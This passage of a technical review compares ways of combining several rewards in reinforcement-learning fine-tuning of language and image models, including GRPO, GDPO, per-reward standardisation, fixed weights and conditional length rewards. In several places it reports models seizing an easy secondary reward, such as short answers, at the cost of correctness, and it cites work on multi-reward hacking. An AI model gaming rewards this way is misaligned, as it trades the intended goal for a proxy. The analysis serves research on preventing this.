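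The gap between 76.3% and 80.7% may be partly chance. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO and GDPO on similar training data and added a third reward for longer reasoning. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, format compliance averaged 85.8% under GRPO and 86.9% under GDPO, with standard deviations of 15.3 and 9.1 points across five runs. If the original runs varied as much, a four-point difference between averages would not be unusual. GDPO did have higher correctness (55.3% against 47.8%), but when the rewards were only correctness and length, it was slightly behind GRPO on two of three models.

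### Short answers before correct ones

On math problems, Liu and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained three models for 500 steps with 16 answers per problem. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but more under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to fall again and the longest responses started to grow.

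The cost is clearest on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Each cell gives accuracy and the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Untuned | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

On one benchmark, GDPO beat GRPO every time, but all six tuned models were less accurate than the untuned ones. Accuracy mostly held steady or rose on the other four benchmarks, where fewer answers had been over the limit before tuning.

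Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, found the opposite ranking when they trained a Qwen3-4B model three times with each method. Average accuracy on the five benchmarks fell from 65.5% to 60.7% under GRPO and to 59.4% under GDPO, and GDPO's answers were shorter. They stopped training after 100 steps, before the point where correctness recovered in the longer runs, so the ranking might have changed with more training. In both experiments, early training favored the length reward over correctness under either method.

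### Dominance by variance and dominance by ease

Differences in variance can't be the main reason for this imbalance. Both maths rewards are 0 or 1, so neither can have a standard deviation above 0.5, and GDPO equalises the standard deviations in every group where both rewards vary. The length reward still improves first, because a model can shorten almost any answer by stopping sooner, whereas solving more problems takes better reasoning.

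The upper limit that a reward's spread places on its gradient helps to separate the two causes. The gradient's actual length is some fraction $\kappa_m$ of that limit:

$$\|\nabla J_m\| = \kappa_m\, \sigma_m \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2}, \qquad 0 \le \kappa_m \le 1$$

A reward that depends on something the model can easily change, such as length, probably has a high $\kappa_m$. A reward can therefore dominate because its spread $\sigma_m$ is large or because $\kappa_m$ is large. Standardising each reward makes the spreads equal but doesn't make the rewards equally easy to improve.

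Standardising each reward separately is therefore a simple way to check whether unequal spreads caused an imbalance. If the imbalance disappears, they were probably the main cause; if it remains, there is another cause. Standardising mostly removed the translation imbalance, but not the rapid early shift towards short answers. The same check would help with the image experiments, where the cause is still unknown.

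### Lowering the weight on length

Liu and colleagues then tried to protect correctness by lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 while keeping the correctness weight at 1. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B at each setting. The table gives AIME accuracy and the share of answers over the limit. In the conditional columns, the model earned the length reward only when its answer was also correct.

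| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Halving the weight of the ordinary length reward changed the share of overlong answers by less than one percentage point under either method. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, and it was still below 5%, compared with 85.6% before training. GRPO's accuracy rose by 3.1 points as the weight fell, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so random sampling could shift a single accuracy figure by about two points even with 16 answers per problem.

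The arithmetic of the sum explains why the weight had so little effect. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $P_s$ if it keeps its answer short and $P_l$ if it writes a long one. The expected totals are $P_s + w$ and $P_l$, where $w$ is the length weight. Writing more pays only if

$$P_l - P_s > w$$

At a weight of 1 this never happens. At 0.5, the longer answer must raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, and few problems are likely to offer that. At 0.25, a gain of just over 25 points is enough. (The rule holds for the plain sum. Under GDPO, the effective weights also depend on the spreads for each problem.)

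*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates GRPO's exact expected updates for a related case, a small artificial problem in which no output can earn both the main and the secondary reward. A low enough weight on the secondary reward kept training on course in some conditions, but no single low weight worked in every condition.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

The conditional reward changes the trade-off itself. A short correct answer earns $1 + w$, a long correct one earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A short wrong answer can therefore no longer tie with a long correct one, and writing more pays when

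$$P_l > (1 + w)\,P_s$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem with a short answer and a 30% chance with a long one. Under the ordinary reward, the short answer has the higher expected total even at a weight of 0.25 (0.35 against 0.30). Under the conditional reward, the long answer has the higher expected total even at a weight of 1 (0.30 against 0.20).

The results fit this account. At equal weights under GDPO, the conditional reward raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untuned model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Average accuracy over all five benchmarks rose from 68.8% to 70.4%. Under GRPO, that average stayed at 68.3% with equal weights but reached 70.6% when the conditional length reward was weighted at 0.25.

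Liu and colleagues conclude that changing the weights has a more predictable effect once the reward is conditional. This holds for GRPO, where overlong answers became steadily more common as the weight fell, but under GDPO nearly all the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

Fang and colleagues provide some independent support. One of their variants compares lengths only among a group's correct answers and adds the gradients of the two rewards directly. It reached 66.0% accuracy with answers averaging 2,400 tokens, while the untuned model scored 65.5% with 3,165 tokens. GRPO with the ordinary length reward scored 60.7%. The variant also clips each reward's update separately, so the new length comparison may not account for the whole gain.

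*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a similar rule in OpenAI's safety training. A response earns a high reward only if it is both safe and helpful, and a truly unsafe response earns zero, so the model can't make up for unsafe content by being more helpful.

The coding experiments in *GDPO* used a conditional length reward from the start. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems, with further rewards for the share of tests passed and, in some runs, for code that ran without errors. No goal got worse under GRPO. On the Codeforces problems, for example, training with all three rewards raised the pass rate from 46.5% to 69.5% and reduced overlong answers from 82.8% to 16.9% and faulty programs from 27.8% to 2.5%. GDPO had a similar pass rate (69.4%), with fewer overlong answers (13.6%) and fewer faulty programs (1.8%). With only the pass-rate and length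 rewards, its pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on the four benchmarks.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Research on training chatbots to be both helpful and harmless usually describes the two goals as conflicting, because a detailed answer can be dangerous and a refusal can be useless. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) starts from this view and adjusts the gradients of two separate reward models. The conflict can also arise inside a single reward model. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) found that reward models trained on both goals often did worse than models trained on one, and that neurons promoting one kind of behaviour often suppressed the other.

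None of this shows that training favours the reward with the larger spread. Comparing GRPO with GDPO is a better test, because GDPO standardises each reward separately, which should shift the result towards whichever reward improved less under GRPO. Two teams ran this comparison, using reward models from the same developer. The table gives average scores for usefulness and harmlessness over three sets of prompts.

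| Experiment | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 5.11 / 6.41 | 5.17 / 6.44 |
| *GD²PO*, Llama 3.2 3B | 5.17 / 6.34 | 5.22 / 6.30 |
| *GD²PO*, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.87 / 5.98 | 5.06 / 6.14 |

Only the Llama model shifted from one reward towards the other, and by no more than 0.05 points. Both scores rose in the other two rows. These results therefore don't suggest that GRPO improved one reward at the expense of the other because their spreads differed. But the spreads may already have been similar, because Fang and colleagues calibrated both reward models on held-out prompts. If their GRPO baseline used the calibrated scores, there was little imbalance left to correct.

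The two papers also differ on how strongly the goals conflict. In *GD²PO*, responses that were above average on one reward and below average on the other remained common throughout training. Fang and colleagues found that the gradients were mostly compatible, and they recorded no conflicts when they added the two gradients directly. Both findings can be true, since a response can be better in one way and worse in another even when the average updates are compatible.

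The imbalance may be greater when the rewards come from different kinds of scorers. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines 0-or-1 checks with reward-model scores under GRPO and describes their mismatched scales as the main obstacle to training on both.

The clearest measurement comes from *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026), in which a small model proposes seven continuations at each step of a response and three scorers help choose among them. The system doesn't fine-tune the answering model on the combined reward. The typical standard deviation of scores within a set of seven was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights and no normalisation, honesty would have about 9% of the influence on the choice instead of a third.

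With normalisation turned off, honesty fell from 0.66 to 0.41 and response quality from 0.79 to 0.60, while safety barely changed. The rewards with the smallest spreads fell the most, as the variance account predicts. But this change also removed normalisation from a later step that combines the scores with the results of a tournament between the continuations, which may have caused some of the decline. Because the system only selects among outputs, the experiment can't show how such an imbalance would build up as training changes the model.

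## Would better-chosen fixed weights be enough?

Most of the fixed sums in these experiments used equal weights or a few preset alternatives, so some of the imbalance may be due to poor weights. Better weights would probably remove much of the imbalance that comes from the rewards' unequal spreads, although no single set suits every prompt and every stage of training. Critics also raise the more serious objection that no choice of weights can achieve some good trade-offs. This is not true of average rewards when a model can randomise freely, but real models are more limited, and users see single outputs rather than averages.

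### The highest total is always Pareto optimal

Let $J_m(\pi)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ on reward $m$. Suppose that $\pi^*$ has the highest possible weighted sum $\sum_m w_m J_m$ and that every weight is positive. Then $\pi^*$ is Pareto optimal. Golan and colleagues give the classical proof, which works by contradiction. If $\pi^*$ were not Pareto optimal, some policy $\pi'$ would dominate it:

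$$J_m(\pi') \ge J_m(\pi^*) \text{ for every } m, \qquad J_j(\pi') > J_j(\pi^*) \text{ for at least one } j$$

If we multiply each inequality by its positive weight and add the results, $\pi'$ has the higher weighted sum, which contradicts the assumption. If a weight is zero, a gain on that reward doesn't raise the sum, so the proof then rules out only a policy that is better on every reward.

The theorem covers only policies that reach the maximum, and fine-tuning can stop short of it. In the five-reward experiment of Zhao and colleagues, MARBLE scored higher than the fixed-sum model on every training reward, so it has the higher total under any positive weights. The adaptive model in *APEX* also has a slightly higher equal-weight total than the equal-weight baseline (3.19 against 3.15, with the scores rescaled as for the hypervolumes). The penalty for moving away from the original model,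 or the change from training prompts to test prompts, may explain part of these gaps. Maximizing a weighted sum can't reach every trade-off, but that can't explain the gaps, because in both cases the model trained on the fixed sum has the lower total.

### A compromise that no weights select

The converse of the theorem would be that every Pareto-optimal result maximises some weighted sum. This can fail. Suppose a generator can draw only three images for a prompt, and the developer must choose one:

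| Image | Legibility | Beauty | Total with weight $w$ on legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible but ugly | 1 | 0 | $w$ |
| Pretty but illegible | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

None of the three images dominates another, so all are Pareto optimal. But either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the compromise never has the highest total. On a graph of legibility against beauty, it lies below the line joining the other two images, leaving a dent in the Pareto front that makes it non-convex.

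Changing the units of a reward doesn't help, because multiplying it by a constant has the same effect as changing its weight. A curved scale can help. If the developer takes the square root of each score before adding, the compromise gets $2\sqrt{0.4} \approx 1.26$ with unit weights, while the other two images still get 1. The weights are still fixed, but gains at the low end of each scale now count for more.

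### What randomising changes

A generator can draw the legible image half the time and the pretty one the other half. Its average scores are then (0.5, 0.5), which are higher than the compromise's scores on both rewards. If the generator can mix images this way, the compromise is no longer Pareto optimal, so excluding it is not a mistake in the weighted sum.

The same reasoning works for any two policies. A policy that follows $\pi_1$ with probability $p$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise has the average rewards

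$$J_m = p\,J_m(\pi_1) + (1-p)\,J_m(\pi_2)$$

The set of achievable averages therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it is convex. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every point on the front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove a sharper result for problems with finitely many states and actions, where the achievable set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. In these problems, sums with positive weights select exactly the Pareto-optimal policies. They also show that this result can fail for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation.

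Even when fixed weights make a particular trade-off optimal, they may not single it out. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) on two rewards. With equal weights, every mixture of the two actions has a weighted sum of 0.5, so the sum doesn't favor any of them. With any other weights, the sum is highest when the policy always takes the same one of the two actions.

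A KL penalty breaks such ties, but a small change in weight can still cause an abrupt switch in what the model draws. Suppose the original model draws only the legible image and the pretty image, each equally often. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy draws the legible one with probability $\sigma\big((2w-1)/\beta\big)$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, raising $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 increases that probability from 12% to 88%. If $\beta$ is 0.01, raising $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 has the same effect. The fixed-sum models of Golan and colleagues showed a similar jump between photorealism and sketches, though it came between weights of 0.75 and 1 rather than near one half, possibly because the rewards had mismatched scales.

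Evenly spaced weights therefore don't necessarily give evenly spaced results. *SURF* (2026) chooses weights so that repeated training runs cover the front evenly.

### Restricted models and single pictures

The convexity argument assumes that a model can represent any mixture of policies. A real network has a limited number of parameters, and there may be no setting of them that reproduces a half-and-half mixture of two fine-tuned versions. A developer could keep both versions and choose between them at random for each request, which makes the achievable set convex again. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) propose this remedy for networks that make predictions in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. This requires storing two networks instead of one.

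Randomising also doesn't give users what they want. Someone who asks for a shop sign gets one picture, and a generator that alternates between ugly legible signs and pretty illegible ones fails every time. *gTLO* (2022), a paper on reinforcement learning with several objectives, distinguishes between scoring the average outcome and averaging the scores of individual outcomes. If a picture's overall score is the lower of its legibility and beauty scores, the mixture's average outcome of (0.5, 0.5) would score 0.5, but each individual picture scores 0, which is worse than the 0.4 the compromise always scores.

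For a weighted sum, the two calculations always agree, so a weighted sum can't express a preference for pictures that are good in both respects. Other ways of combining each picture's two scores can, such as taking the lower score or the product. The conditional length reward works similarly, crediting brevity only in correct answers, and it solves the problem without changing the weights during training.

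### Do fixed weights provably fail?

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) states that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts and therefore give suboptimal results. The geometric argument is sound, because each set of weights corresponds to a flat surface that touches the achievable set from outside, and such a surface can't touch the bottom of a dent.

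But the proof applies only if the Pareto front is non-convex. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that linear scalarisation can recover all of a convex front. Lu and colleagues train language models, which sample their outputs at random, and judge them by average scores. Under those conditions, the achievable set is convex unless the network's limitations prevent it.

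They argue that random sampling makes the relation between a model's parameters and its average rewards highly non-convex, but this does not imply that the front is non-convex. Suppose a model with one parameter $\theta$ draws the legible image with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and the pretty one otherwise. Its average rewards, $\sigma(\theta)$ and $1-\sigma(\theta)$, are curved functions of $\theta$, but they always sum to 1, so the front is a straight line. A non-convex relation can trap training at a poor solution, but that is a failure to maximise the weighted sum, and training with changing weights could get stuck too.

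Their own baselines also suggest that something other than the shape of the front was at work. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using three preset weightings. Under GRPO, the weighting with only 0.25 on accuracy beat the one with 0.5 on all three measures:

| Weights (accuracy / conciseness / clarity) | Accuracy | Response length | Clarity |
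|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.832 | 701 tokens | 0.962 |
| 0.25 / 0.375 / 0.375 | 0.837 | 650 tokens | 0.970 |

Each figure is an average over the run's non-dominated checkpoints. By the theorem, policies that exactly maximise positively weighted sums of the rewards never dominate one another, so the gap must come from incomplete training, noise, or a difference between the training rewards and the test measures.

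### Setting weights by measured spread

Liang and colleagues list sensitivity to scale and mismatched calibration among the faults of weighted sums. Calibration is the easier charge to answer. If a developer wants reward $m$ to have influence $v_m$, the effective-weight formula suggests

$$w_m = \frac{v_m}{\bar\sigma_m}$$

where $\bar\sigma_m$ is the reward's typical standard deviation within a group. In the earlier example with spreads of 0.30 for OCR accuracy and 0.02 for the aesthetic score, equal influence requires an aesthetic weight 15 times as large. Measuring the spreads takes only a batch of outputs from the untuned model. The developer should calculate the standard deviation within each group and then average over prompts. The standard deviation over the whole batch would also include differences between prompts, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean.

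But a fixed weight can't match a spread that varies between prompts. Suppose half the prompts ask for long words, where OCR accuracy has a spread of 0.30, and half ask for short words, where it has a spread of 0.05. The aesthetic score has a spread of 0.02 on both. The average OCR spread is 0.175, so the formula makes the aesthetic weight 8.75 times the OCR weight. OCR accuracy still has 1.7 times the influence of the aesthetic score on long words, while the aesthetic score has 3.5 times the influence of OCR accuracy on short words.

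A pass-or-fail reward varies less as the model gets close to succeeding every time. Lu and colleagues found that some rewards level off much sooner than others, so weights that suit the start of training may not suit the end.

Even so, an error by a factor of two or three is much smaller than the original factor of 15. Fixed weights also keep the trade-off between actual scores constant, so one wrong letter offsets the same gain in beauty score on every prompt. That is an advantage if the developer cares more about a consistent trade-off than about giving each reward equal influence.

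### Giving unreliable rewards less weight

Inverse-spread weights give every reward equal influence, even one that is mostly noise. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set weights by reliability instead. They had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the responses in about 70,000 human-labelled pairs on ten safety rules, such as one against stereotyping. They then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which measures how evenly the ratings are distributed over the possible values. Ratings for rules with higher entropy matched human preferences less often. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and this accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined.

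*ENCORE* therefore gives rule $k$, with entropy $H_k$, the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 2 by default, so a rule gets about 61% as much weight as one whose entropy is one unit lower. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of how well reward models identify the better response, accuracy was 88.5% with these weights and 85.5% with equal ones. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different base model, overall accuracy was 83.1% with these weights and 77.7% with equal ones.

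Entropy and spread measure different things. Ratings divided equally between 0 and 1 have a large standard deviation but lower entropy than ratings scattered evenly over five values close together. A rule with high entropy can also be reliable, since it could use the whole scale evenly and still always rate the better response higher. Li and colleagues prove that a high-entropy rule gets almost no weight when training chooses the weights, but their proof assumes that the rule doesn't rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones, and it is this assumption that makes the rule useless. The evidence linking entropy to unreliability is a correlation measured across ten rules, and the experiments test the reward model without using it to fine-tune a policy.

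### The dispute in multi-task learning

Researchers in multi-task learning had a similar debate a few years earlier. They train one network on several prediction tasks and usually minimise a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. Many developed optimisers that adjust the weights or gradients during training to reduce conflict between tasks.

Two papers in 2022 questioned whether these optimisers were better than a weighted sum. According to Hu and colleagues, Xin and colleagues found no improvement over carefully tuned weighted sums, and Kurin and colleagues found that a weighted sum with standard regularisation matched or beat the more complex methods.

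Hu and colleagues replied by showing a theoretical limit on fixed weights. They studied two-layer linear networks whose shared layer is too narrow to fit every task perfectly. They analysed two extreme cases, in which the shared layer has either one unit or one unit fewer than the number of tasks. In both cases, the achievable results form several curved surfaces, and some balanced Pareto-optimal results lie in valleys where these surfaces meet, which no fixed weights can reach. They also tried 100,000 random weightings on three tasks from a robotics dataset. The results clustered around solutions that favoured one or two tasks, while two specialised optimisers found balanced solutions.

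This counterexample shows that tuning the weights isn't always enough, but it depends on the network being too small. When the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, one solution is best for every task, and any positive weights find it. Fine-tuning through a small set of added parameters also restricts a model, but we can't tell from the result for linear networks whether that restriction creates dents in the Pareto front of an image generator or language model.

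*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023), a larger study from the same year, found more benefit from tuning. It tested many weightings on several image datasets and model sizes. Equal weights were rarely the best, even when the goal was the plain average of the task scores, and tuning mattered most when the tasks were very unequal. Good weights for a small model often worked well for a larger one, so a developer could search on the small model with less compute. The number of training runs in a search still grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Trying five values for each of three independent weights takes 125 runs, and adding a fourth weight raises this to 625. Royer and colleagues therefore used population-based training, which trains several models in parallel and shifts their weights towards those of the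 most successful ones.

Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) updated the comparison in *AutoScale*, with ten specialised optimisers and three datasets of street and indoor scenes. The table gives the average drop in performance compared with using a separate network for each task, so negative figures are improvements.

| Method | NuScenes | CityScapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14% | 10.62% | 0.97% |
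| Best of 20 fixed weightings | −0.44% | −1.42% | −6.73% |
| Best specialised optimiser for each dataset | 0.63% | −0.92% | −6.35% |
| *AutoScale* | −0.37% | −0.03% | −5.67% |

The best fixed weights beat every specialised optimiser on all three datasets, while equal weights did much worse. A study that compared the optimisers only with equal weights would have reached the opposite conclusion. However, the best of 20 runs benefits from luck, and the margins on CityScapes and NYUv2 are small. The average also hides some imbalance. On NYUv2, the tasks that got worse under the best fixed weights lost 3.29% in total, compared with 1.04% under FairGrad, the best specialised optimiser there.

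*AutoScale* estimates good fixed weights within a single run. Yang and colleagues noticed that better weightings tended to make the tasks' weighted gradients more equal in length. Their program measures gradients and adjusts the weights during the first fifth of training, then fixes the weights at the average of its latest estimates for the rest of the run. The version in the table minimises the condition number of the weighted gradients, which is lowest when they are equally long and at right angles. On NuScenes, where one run takes 156 hours, this avoids a search that would take 3,120 hours.

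This approach could correct for more than unequal spreads if applied to rewards, because the length of a reward's gradient also depends on how easily the model can improve that reward. Inverse-spread weights don't account for this. But gradients are noisier in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, and weights chosen in the first fifth of a run would stay the same even if a reward levelled off later.

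### Do studies of reward imbalance tune their baselines?

Few of the studies of reward imbalance compare their methods with anything close to tuned weights.

| Study | Fixed weights in the baseline |
|---|---|
| *APEX* | One equal weighting |
| Zhao and colleagues | One weighted sum |
| Fan and colleagues | One equal weighting |
| Ichihara and colleagues | Plain sum of the raw scores |
| Lu and colleagues | Three preset weightings |
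| Golan and colleagues | Five evenly spaced weightings |
| Liu and colleagues, *GDPO* | Four weights for the length reward |

The sweep in *GDPO* comes closest to tuning the weights, but it varies only one weight and covers only one model. Golan and colleagues use five weightings to trace a trade-off between sketch and photorealism rewards, but they don't correct for the rewards' spreads. If the sketch reward had ten times the spread of the photorealism reward, equal influence would need a photorealism weight of about 0.91, and they tested no weight between 0.75 and 1.

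These comparisons show that a new method can beat an untuned sum, but not how much of the gain better weights would have achieved. One extra training run with inverse-spread weights would help answer this with little added compute. A full search over weights is a harder baseline to beat, but it takes much more compute. A method that matched the best of 20 weightings in a single run would still be useful.

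## Does putting every reward on the same scale restore balance?

Standardising each reward before adding it to the others makes its influence on the advantage match its chosen weight, on every prompt and throughout training. Without standardising, fixed weights can do this only on average. But rewards with equal influence don't necessarily improve equally. Standardising also magnifies tiny differences in score, which may come from errors in the scorer rather than real differences between the outputs.

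### Normalise-then-sum, step by step

For each prompt, the program standardises the group's scores on each reward separately and then adds the results, using the chosen weights:

$$V^{(i)} = \sum_m w_m \frac{r_m^{(i)} - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

Each standardised reward has a standard deviation of 1, so reward $m$ enters the sum with coefficient $w_m$ instead of $w_m \sigma_m$. This is equivalent to an ordinary sum with weights $w_m/\sigma_m$, recalculated for every prompt in every round.

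In the earlier example, OCR accuracy had a spread of 0.30 and the aesthetic score had a spread of 0.02, so equal weights gave OCR accuracy 15 times as much influence. When each reward is standardised separately, both coefficients are 0.5. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.707. Rescaling that to 1 gives each reward an effective weight of 0.707, and each accounts for half the variance of the advantage. A wrong letter lowers the OCR reward by 0.1, a third of its standard deviation, so an increase of about 0.007 in the aesthetic score now offsets it, compared with 0.1 in the plain sum.

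This exchange rate varies between prompts, unlike the one set by fixed weights. On short words, where OCR accuracy might have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the same 0.1 drop is two standard deviations, so it takes an aesthetic gain of 0.04 to offset it.

A reward's unit of measurement no longer matters, just as it doesn't when there is only one reward. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change how MO-GRPO ranks the outputs. The advantages also stay the same. However, many programs add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so a change of unit still has some effect when the reward's spread is about as small as that constant. A nonlinear change of scale, such as taking square roots, also affects the result.

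### Three versions

MO-GRPO uses $V$ as the advantage, with every weight set to one. GDPO also divides $V$ by its standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts. (It subtracts the batch mean as well, but that is already zero.) *APEX* standardises $V$ again within each group.

The difference appears when a batch contains more than one kind of group. The table uses the four restaurant signs, where lettering and beauty had a correlation of −0.8, and a second group of four images where the two rewards are perfectly correlated.

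| Version | Advantages where the rewards disagree | Advantages where they agree |
|---|---|---|
| MO-GRPO | 0, 0.89, −0.89, 0 | 2.68, 0.89, −0.89, −2.68 |
| GDPO | 0, 0.60, −0.60, 0 | 1.81, 0.60, −0.60, −1.81 |
| *APEX*, equal weights | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

All three methods rank the restaurant signs the same way. The sign with perfect lettering is the least attractive, and the prettiest sign has the worst lettering, so both get an advantage of zero. The plain sum gave them 1 and −1, respectively. The sign that is slightly above average on both rewards now gets all the credit.

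GDPO's extra step keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. The sum of $K$ uncorrelated standardised rewards has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K}$, so without this step four rewards would produce updates twice as strong as one. Liu and colleagues report that some runs failed to converge without it. The step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the balance between rewards or between prompts.

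Rescaling within the group changes the balance between prompts. With two equally weighted rewards, $V$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is their correlation in the group. Dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 1.05 when $\rho$ is 0.8, by 3.2 when $\rho$ is −0.8 and by 14 when $\rho$ is −0.99. When the rewards nearly cancel, the small remainder therefore gets as much total weight as the combined reward in a group where they agree. The remainder may be a real compromise between the rewards or mostly noise.

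*APEX* needs to control the overall scale because its weights change during training, which would otherwise change the size of the update. Dividing over the batch would also do this, with fewer side effects on individual prompts, but the paper doesn't compare that approach with its own.

It does test the value of standardising as a whole. Over the first 400 steps, a version with adaptive weights but without the two-stage scheme stagnated on PickScore, DeQA and the aesthetic score, while the full method kept improving. The adaptive weights may have reacted differently in the two runs, and no run combined standardised rewards with fixed equal weights. Still, the result agrees with the photorealism and sketch experiment of Golan and colleagues and with the translation results, where standardising before summing also produced a better balance.

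### Equal scale is not equal progress

Zhao and colleagues normalised each of their five rewards separately and gave them equal coefficients. GenEval reached 0.86 and OCR accuracy 0.89, compared with 0.93 and 0.96 when their method calculated the coefficients from gradients. PickScore had lagged most under the plain weighted sum, but with normalised rewards the rule-based ones were neglected instead.

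One likely reason is that some rewards are easier to improve than others, as with the length reward in GDPO's maths experiments.

Correlation between rewards may also play a part. Ichihara and colleagues show that under MO-GRPO, with a large group, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(r_m, A) = \frac{1 + Z_m}{\sqrt{K + Y}}$$

Here $Z_m$ is the sum of reward $m$'s correlations with the other rewards, and $Y$ is the sum of $Z_m$ over all rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.5 for four. If some rewards are positively correlated, they raise each other's correlation with the advantage.

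PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore all use CLIP-type networks to score an image against its prompt. Suppose they have a correlation of 0.5 with one another and none with GenEval or OCR accuracy. With equal coefficients, each of the three then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, while the two rule-based rewards each have only 0.35. General appeal has more influence because three similar rewards measure it, while composition and spelling have one each. The correlations between rewards are assumed, so this only shows that overlap could produce the pattern.

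A reward can even be negatively correlated with the advantage. If two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and −0.6 with the third, the third has a correlation of −0.13 with the advantage. The update then tends to favour outputs that are slightly worse on the third reward, despite the equal weights.

Standardising the rewards makes such problems easier to correct, because doubling a reward's weight then doubles its influence relative to any other reward on every prompt where both vary. The developer still has to find out which rewards need more weight.

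### When the spread is tiny

In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of how standardising rewards discards the size of the gaps between them. Four images have CLIPScores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390. Four others have 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both groups get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, though the gaps in the second group are a tenth as wide. Sun, Wang and colleagues argue that such narrow gaps may be noise, and they show sets of images for the same prompt in which CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 barely vary from image to image.

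A reward with a narrow spread can still be reliable. CLIPScore's unit is arbitrary, and a precise scorer could reliably separate images by 0.001. Reliability depends on how large the real differences are relative to the scorer's errors. Dividing by the standard deviation scales both equally, so it doesn't make the reward less reliable, but it does change how much of the update depends on that reward.

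Suppose that in the example with spreads of 0.30 and 0.02, three quarters of the variance in the aesthetic score comes from errors in the scorer. The variance of the advantage then divides up as follows:

| Source | Sum-then-normalise | Normalise-then-sum |
|---|---|---|
| OCR accuracy | 99.6% | 50% |
| Real differences in beauty | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Errors in the aesthetic score | 0.3% | 37.5% |

Training barely pushes the model to make its pictures more beautiful unless the rewards are standardised separately before they are added, because the beauty scores are tightly bunched. Separate standardisation makes the share of real information about beauty in the signal over a hundred times larger, but errors then make up more than a third of it, so the model also learns from the beauty reward's mistakes.

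Random errors in a reward mainly slow learning, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for strong colours, doesn't average out. If the real differences between images are small, that bias may determine which image wins in many groups, and the model will learn the same bias.

Rule-based rewards can have the same problem late in training. Suppose a generator spells a ten-letter word correctly in all 24 images, but the recognition model misreads one letter in one of them. The OCR rewards then have a spread of just 0.02, and the misread image gets a standardised score of −4.8, the same score it would get if its lettering were completely illegible.

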